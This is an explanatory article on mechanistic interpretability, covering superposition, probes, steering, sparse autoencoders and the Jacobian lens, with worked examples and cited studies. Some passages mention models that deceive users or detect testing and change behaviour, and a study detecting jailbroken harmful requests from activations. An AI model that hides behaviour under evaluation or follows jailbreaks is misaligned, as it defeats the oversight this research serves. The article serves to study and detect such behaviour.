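# How interpretable modern neural networks are, and whether interpretability scales to more capable systems

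## What it means to understand a neural network

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes language models as "grown, not built". At the end of 2025, the index page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, still opened by saying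 that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Researchers want to explain neural networks partly out of scientific curiosity and partly to catch models that deceive their users or predict what models will do in situations no one has tried. How close they are to explaining one depends on what counts as an explanation, which is easier to describe using a concrete model as an example.

### From a prompt to the next word

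Most large language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a competent model completes it with "Paris". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. This is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

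A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head working at "is" computes how much weight to give each earlier position, extracts some of the information in the residual stream there, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Without this step nothing about champagne could reach the end of the sentence. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function (a common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero), and adds a combination of the results back into the stream. Each of these thousands of units is a neuron. Since every part only adds, the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

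final vector = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position.

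Anyone who holds the weights can reproduce each of these numbers exactly. What they get is a complete record of the arithmetic, which is not yet an account of why it yields "Paris". Elhage and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and the transformer's design makes it harder in a specific way. One could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and obtain a model with identical behaviour and different numbers everywhere in the stream. So the 512th number in an activation has no meaning that the architecture gives it. (In trained models the coordinates do turn out to have some special significance, which Anthropic's researchers provisionally traced in 2023 to the training algorithm, but this falls well short of a label on each number.)

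The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has at most some tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Features and superposition

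Neurons looked like a better place to search for meaning because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In image models, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. This seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore speak of features instead. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that stands for one property or concept, such as that the text is in French, that the sentence is a question, or that the topic is France. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three candidate definitions and tentatively favoured defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still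 found no satisfactory formal definition.

Linear representation is the idea that features are directions and combine by addition. If feature *i* has direction *aᵢ* and is present with strength *zᵢ*, the activation is *z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …*. A network may take many nonlinear steps to work out whether a text is about France; only the final step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. There is a good deal of evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features work like this. The strong version, that all features do, has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. For instance, some models store the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures.

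A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Call them France, chess and rain, and point them 120 degrees apart:

France = (1, 0), chess = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, multiply the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add up. Any two of these directions give −0.5 when multiplied together, which is the cosine of 120 degrees, and each gives 1 with itself. The readouts follow:

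| Active features | Readouts (France, chess, rain) | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| France and chess | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only France is present, the overlap produces false readings for chess and rain, but they are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. When France and chess are both present, each halves the other's reading. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Both coordinates of the activation are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second responds to chess and rain.

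Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and for those the readout is perfect. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 43%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never did this. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training. It is much less clear how much of this geometry carries over to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged.

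Superposition can store a very large number of features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, and each must be readable with a weighted sum, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as *k²* log *m*. Squaring the number of stored features therefore only doubles the requirement, while doubling the number active together about quadruples it. A nonlinear decoder could work with about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. In the triangle, a nonlinear decoder designed for cases where at least one feature is off could recover France and chess at full strength from 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which a weighted sum cannot do.

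Researchers must therefore find the model's features before they can interpret them. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, are one attempt to find them.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

Knowing what a network represents is the most modest of them. The word "France" appears in neither the champagne prompt nor the answer, so a researcher who found a France feature in the middle-layer activations would learn something about the model's internal state that the text does not reveal. But the researcher might still not know where the feature came from or whether any later layer uses it.

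Knowing how the network computes its answer means identifying the parts that carry out each step and the connections between them, together called a circuit. The model may go from champagne to France and then from France to Paris, or it may have learned a direct association between champagne and Paris because the words often occur together. Either way, the output is the same. To rule out such shortcuts, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts, which no training text could have linked. Models failed to chain two invented facts, but could often chain an invented one with ordinary knowledge. For example, after learning that Python is the favourite programming language of someone named Kevin, they could name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. So models can compute an answer in two steps, though not dependably, and a correct answer is poor evidence that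 they did so in a given case.

Most people outside the field would expect someone who understands a neural network to be able to predict or explain its behaviour, such as what it will say if the prompt describes champagne as a Californian wine or the user insists that the capital of France is Lyon. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Someone who has asked a model a thousand questions about capitals can predict its next answer fairly well without looking inside it. Interpretability is useful where past behaviour is a poor guide, and researchers disagree about whether knowing a network's features is enough to predict its behaviour in those cases.

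### Probes, steering and ablation

The easiest way to look for a France feature is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher gathers texts that imply France and texts that imply other countries, records the activations for each text at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of them that is high for the France texts and low for the others. The researcher then tests the probe's accuracy on new texts.

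High accuracy from a probe for France means that information about France, or about something correlated with it, is present and easy to extract. The probe may be detecting mentions of wine or accented letters, which also appear in texts about France, or one of the many accidental patterns that a classifier can find in thousands of dimensions. Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the researchers haven't tested for. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of games of Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" on the same network reached 99%.

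Finding out whether a feature matters requires intervening on it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's vector to the activation while the model runs, *h* + *αv*, and the remaining layers then work from the changed activation. Ablation removes the feature, or a whole component such as an attention head, to see what depends on it. Combining the two replaces one concept with another. If swapping France for China changed the answer to the champagne prompt from "Paris" to "Beijing", the answer must have depended on the France feature, which would be evidence against the direct-association explanation.

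Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They replaced the representation of France with that of China inside a Claude model, and its completions about France's capital, language and continent changed to China's. The intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 such trials on countries, months, animals and number words.

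An experiment in the same paper shows why the distinction between correlation and cause matters. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, with different tasks, and could detect the language's name in its activations about equally often in every task. They then replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French. When the task was to identify the passage's language, the model's answer changed to French, and when the task was to name a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still produced fluent Spanish, which shows that this task didn't depend on the representation even though it was present.

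Interventions can also mislead. They may push a network into states that never occurred in training, and other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one. Changing one feature can also affect others that overlap with it. In the triangle, adding one unit of France lowers the readings for chess and rain by half a unit each. Garg and colleagues show that the best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the direction along which the network stores it, so a good probe may make a poor steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, directions can also drift between layers or languages. Still, observing a predicted causal effect rules out far more rival explanations than observing a correlation does.

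### Three things "scales" can mean

When people ask whether interpretability scales, they often mean with the number of parameters. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers. A larger network has more components and longer paths between them, and probably more features. Researchers can measure how size affects an interpretability method by applying it to models of several sizes.

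Better data or further training can make a model more capable without making it bigger. As models become more capable, their concepts and procedures may move away from the ones people know how to look for. In an early example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a method using Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. A sufficiently capable model may also detect when it is being tested and change its behaviour.

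Interpretability methods can also require a lot of compute. A causal test usually requires a separate run of the model for each component under study, so checking a million candidate features on one prompt would take a million runs. Faster approximations exist, but they are somewhat less accurate. Sparse autoencoders require training an additional network for every layer they cover, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. A method could stay accurate on ever larger models and still be of little use because running it on more than a few prompts would take too much compute.

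Evaluating an interpretability method therefore means asking which of the three kinds of understanding it provides, how well causal tests support that understanding, and whether the method still provides it in larger and more capable models at a price developers can pay.

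## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can only find a feature that someone has already thought of and collected labelled examples for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a much simpler network than the model it studies, and it learns without labels to express the model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a latent, may or may not match a real feature of the model. If the latents did match, a researcher could read through the dictionary to learn what the model represents, including features nobody had thought to look for.

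### Training and labelling a dictionary

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream halfway through its layers. They run a large amount of ordinary text through the model and record the activation *x* at every token.

The SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for each latent *i* by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adding a constant and applying a ReLU:

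*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

There are usually many times more latents than numbers in *x*. The second layer, the decoder, stores a direction *vᵢ* for each latent and rebuilds the activation by adding these directions up in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f₁v₁* + *f₂v₂* + …

Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the recorded activations:

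loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f₁*‖*v₁*‖ + *f₂*‖*v₂*‖ + …)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) used this version. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of *vᵢ* because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

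The earlier example of France, chess and rain, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, shows why the penalty is needed. When only France is active, the activation is (1, 0), and a dictionary with the three true directions rebuilds it with a single latent at strength 1. A dictionary turned by 60 degrees can also rebuild it, by adding the two latents on either side, each at strength 1. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is twice as large for the second, so the true directions give a lower loss. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the sparsest description of the activations is also the one the model uses.

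The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strongly its latents are present. If an activation is exactly *a* times one latent's direction, taken to have length 1, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this with a design called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

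Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. Naming a latent requires examining the texts that activate it and describing what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, another language model usually does this. In the procedure that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe, the labelling model receives passages on which the latent is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, and writes a description. It then estimates how strongly the latent activates on new passages. The latent's interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true strengths.

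Such scores can make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the much broader description "stop" still scored well. Smith and colleagues point out that averages over latents are also misleading. A dictionary could have many rare latents with clear labels and a few meaningless ones that are active all the time and do most of the reconstruction.

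### The large dictionaries of 2024

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether this would work on a model people used. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

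Many of the latents were abstract. One in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and to pictures of it, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

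Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its strength made the model produce an error message for correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These interventions test whether the latent affects the model's output, which a probe's accuracy can't show. Templeton and colleagues had picked these examples because they were easy to interpret, but a random sample of latents was also more interpretable than a random sample of neurons. For 82% of the latents examined in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons.

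On average, a token activated fewer than 300 latents, and the dictionaries used these to explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations (always guessing the average activation would explain 0%). In the largest dictionary, about 12 million latents were in use. The other 65% were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sampled tokens activated them.

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They had trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens, using changes to the training procedure that reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. To measure how much the dictionary's reconstruction lost, they substituted it for GPT-4's activations and ran the remaining layers as usual. The altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

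That figure makes the dictionary look much worse than the measure researchers had usually reported, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on that measure. But zeroing the residual stream leaves a model almost useless, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The compute comparison is more informative because the last small improvements in a language model's loss take the most compute and account for many of its abilities.

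### What the reconstruction leaves out

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error fitted a curve that levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. Their formula for GPT-4 implies that, with 128 active latents per token, roughly 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents the dictionary had. They suggested that activations might contain structure or noise that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

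Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error SAEs leave when they reconstruct activations. They took existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations and subtracted each reconstruction from the original. They then fitted a linear function to predict the error from the activation. It could predict about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part seems to include ordinary features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrank as SAEs grew.

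The other half of the error, which no linear formula could predict, stayed about constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes, for a fixed number of active latents. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this half, 59% of its variance remained unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the linearly predictable half, and the latents were harder to label. Choosing the latents' strengths with a slower and better algorithm hardly reduced this error. Adding either half back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that half's size, so the unpredictable half wasn't just harmless noise. These results are evidence that current SAEs of any size can't capture part of what a model computes with. The evidence is weaker for other layers, where this half of the error fell somewhat with larger dictionaries.

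A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations in ways no one can check. Still, the result shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance with mostly wrong directions, and that figure is close to what Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet.

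### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, training the same SAE twice should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the weights' starting values.

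The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder directions, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Only 42% of latents met these criteria. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30% of their latents.

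The unmatched latents were harder to label on average, but many were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest latent in the second dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So each training run finds some real patterns and misses others.

The consistency of SAEs depends on their design. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation strength were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of the older type found more than 90% agreement. Longer training improved consistency, but adding latents reduced it, which weakens the case that scale will fix the problem. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model actually uses.

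Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it hard to say how many San Francisco features Claude has.

Absorption is related to splitting but more dangerous. A dictionary may contain a latent for "starts with the letter L" that is active on most such words but not on "lion", because a separate latent for "lion" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two unit vectors at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Using two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2, but a single latent pointing along the sum incurs only √2, or about 1.41. Similarly, a latent for deception might not activate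 in cases that have their own, more specific latent, so someone relying on it would get no warning.

Other concepts have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it came up in the text. A concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. A combination of latents may still represent a concept that has none of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer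 features than the model contains, and that finding the rest with current methods would take far more compute than training Claude had taken.

### Curved representations

Some of these problems may arise because an SAE describes everything with straight directions, while models do not always store things that way. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, lists several cases. The months of the year form a loop in activation space, as the days of the week do. The years of history lie along a smooth curve. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model also represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a smooth curve.

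The counting example shows why a curve might be convenient. To break lines at a fixed width, a model must track how many characters it has written since the last break, a count that no token provides. It could represent the count by the strength of the activation along a single direction, but then the value for 80 would have to be eighty times as large as the value for 1. The activation can stay about the same length if the counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Neighbouring counts are still close together, while counts further apart point in different directions and are easy to distinguish.

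Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. An SAE can cover one in more than one way. For example, if the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle, seven latents could cover it by each pointing at one day, with one active at a time. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down could also cover it, with at most two active at once serving as coordinates. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) calls the first solution shattering and the second compact capture. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips and found both solutions, depending on how many latents they allowed to be active.

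Activations from real networks gave an intermediate result, called dilution, in which a moderate number of latents each cover a stretch of the shape and overlap with their neighbours. In one case the shape was a temperature scale, with a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" active at one end and a latent for extreme heat active at the other. Both labels are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model has a temperature scale.

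A circle or a scale has no natural place to be cut into pieces, so two training runs might well cut it differently, and a larger dictionary might well cut it more finely. Paulo and Belrose mention this as a possible reason for their results. It could also explain disappointing returns from larger dictionaries. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an SAE could in principle keep using additional latents for ever finer pieces of a few curved shapes, and end up with far fewer distinct features than latents. It is not yet known whether real SAEs do this.

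To address the shortcomings of existing dictionaries, Goodfire's researchers study latents in groups. They record which latents are active on which activations, cluster those whose patterns depend on one another, and examine the shape of the activations in the space each cluster spans. This method recovered several recognisable shapes from Llama 3.1 8B that no one had specified beforehand. The researchers consider the method inefficient, however, and Goodfire has begun developing dictionaries whose entries can be multidimensional from the start.

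The shapes also matter for computation. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026) describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by operating on circular representations of them, and reports that steering along a curve changes behaviour more cleanly than steering in a straight line. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts and is biased towards finding concepts that fit them. If so, no single design will find every concept, and a researcher who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

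### Detecting harmful intent

An imperfect dictionary might still be good enough for practical purposes. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, even when a request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals.

The training set had 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some of them altered to make the task harder. Some harmful prompts included one of four jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts made an innocent request about harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of innocent request absent from the training set. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on this test because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less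 likely to pick up accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

Instead, the ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. It scored 0.999, where the score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe using around 20 latents did fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

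To see whether the SAE was losing relevant information, the researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations. Its score was only about 0.002 lower than with the original activations on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds. So the SAE left out some information useful for recognising harmful intent.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and others (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods across many datasets, concentrating on conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few examples, wrong labels, rare categories and shifts between training and test data. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers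 found a strong enough method to compare them with. Results like these contributed to DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned whether this was a fair test, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten a linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would hurt its performance however good the latents are. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people want interpretability for tasks like detecting harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Both points seem partly right. The experiment is poor evidence about whether latents match real features, but it gives good reason to start with a linear probe when labelled examples are available.

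### Searching for what no one has labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the main defence of SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but are powerful tools for discovering ones they don't. In their view, some studies of SAEs have been so discouraging and others so positive because they set these different kinds of task.

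In the DeepMind project, an SAE helped reveal a flaw in the datasets. Early on, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental formatting differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe's excellent result depended partly on the SAE. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

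Marks sees another advantage in cases where the concept is known but nobody has data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed this reliance by switching off the latents related to gender, without examples labelled by gender. Here too a cruder method worked well: deleting gendered words from the text. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, which made him less confident that the approach would work on harder ones. He still argues that interpretability could in principle solve problems of this kind, and that almost no other technique could.

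Many of the failures described above matter less for discovery. A researcher who wants ideas about what a model may be representing can use a dictionary that misses half the concepts and changes with the random seed, as long as they test those ideas by other means. One participant in the same discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which statisticians use to explore data without assuming that the clusters are the true categories. But such a dictionary can't assure a researcher that something is absent from the model. Some researchers originally hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it would never lie, but current SAEs are nowhere near complete enough for that.

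Most current uses of SAEs are exploratory. *BehaviorBox* (2025) finds narrow kinds of text on which one language model does better than another by applying an SAE to text combined with the probabilities the models assign to it. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to the vectors that neural networks compute from observations of the Earth. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs to audit models for bias and safety problems and to generate hypotheses in the social and health sciences. Anthropic's researchers have intervened on SAE latents to study the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview. Transcoders, a variant of SAEs, supply the features for diagrams that trace a language model's computation step by step.

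## Reading unspoken concepts with the Jacobian lens

Unlike SAEs, lens methods need no separate labelling step, because they take their labels from the model's vocabulary. A model applies its unembedding only to the final residual-stream vector. But since all layers add to the same stream, a researcher can also apply it to the vector at an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens, because the scores are called logits.

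The logit lens works in late layers, where the residual stream is close to its final state, but it often produces nonsense in earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, gives an example in which a model works out that a question is about the planet Mars and then answers "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the late layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

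Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, had already called the logit lens brittle. Their tuned lens applies a linear map plus a constant at each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. But this training makes it poor at showing the steps before the answer. On the Mars question, it showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

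### The averaged Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained correction with a measurement of cause and effect. If a small change is made to one number in the residual stream at some layer, the later layers pass it on, and the final vector changes too. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one column for each number in the earlier vector and one row for each number in the final one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this table over many contexts:

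*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t′*) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*_final(*t′*) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and about a thousand prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own output step:

readout = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

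*W* is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting *J*ₗ to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

A model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows the difference. Suppose its unembedding takes the score for "France" from the first number of the final vector and the score for "chess" from the second, but a middle layer stores these concepts the other way round, so that France is (0, 1). The logit lens would wrongly score this vector as 0 for France and 1 for chess.

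Now suppose that researchers measure the Jacobian on two prompts. Each row of this table gives the effect on the final vector of raising one number in the middle layer by one unit:

| Number raised | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8) |
| Second | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) |

Prompt A might be about a French chess champion, so that more France in the activation also makes "chess" more likely. In prompt B, more France makes "chess" less likely. Averaging cancels these two effects and leaves the general tendency for a higher second number to make the model more likely to say "France". For the activation (0, 1), the J-lens therefore gives France a score of 0.8 and chess a score of 0. If we leave out the rescaling, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 69% and 31%.

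Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he explains why the Jacobian works better than a trained map. A trained map learns what usually follows from an activation. If activations that represent France often lead to "Paris", the map can output "Paris" before the model has computed it. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a change too small to trigger the further processing that would produce such associations.

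Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model needed. The J-lens found it most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for rhymes, misspelt words and order of operations in arithmetic. On the factual questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, a task it is not meant for.

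The Jacobian lens's readouts include judgements that appear nowhere in the text. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the top tokens included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was 1000 mg, they included "safe" and "safely".

### The J-space

The J-lens assigns each token a vector, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the activation. In the two-dimensional example, the vectors for France and chess are (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0). Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation, and finding such a sum is uninformative by itself.

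Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding nonnegative multiples of at most *k* J-lens vectors. They usually set *k* to 25 or less. In the earlier example, where the vectors for France, chess and rain are 120 degrees apart in a plane, setting *k* = 1 would make the J-space three rays from the origin rather than the whole plane. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. An algorithm finds this point approximately.

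The figure of 25 comes from rebuilding activations with more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 vectors. These vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

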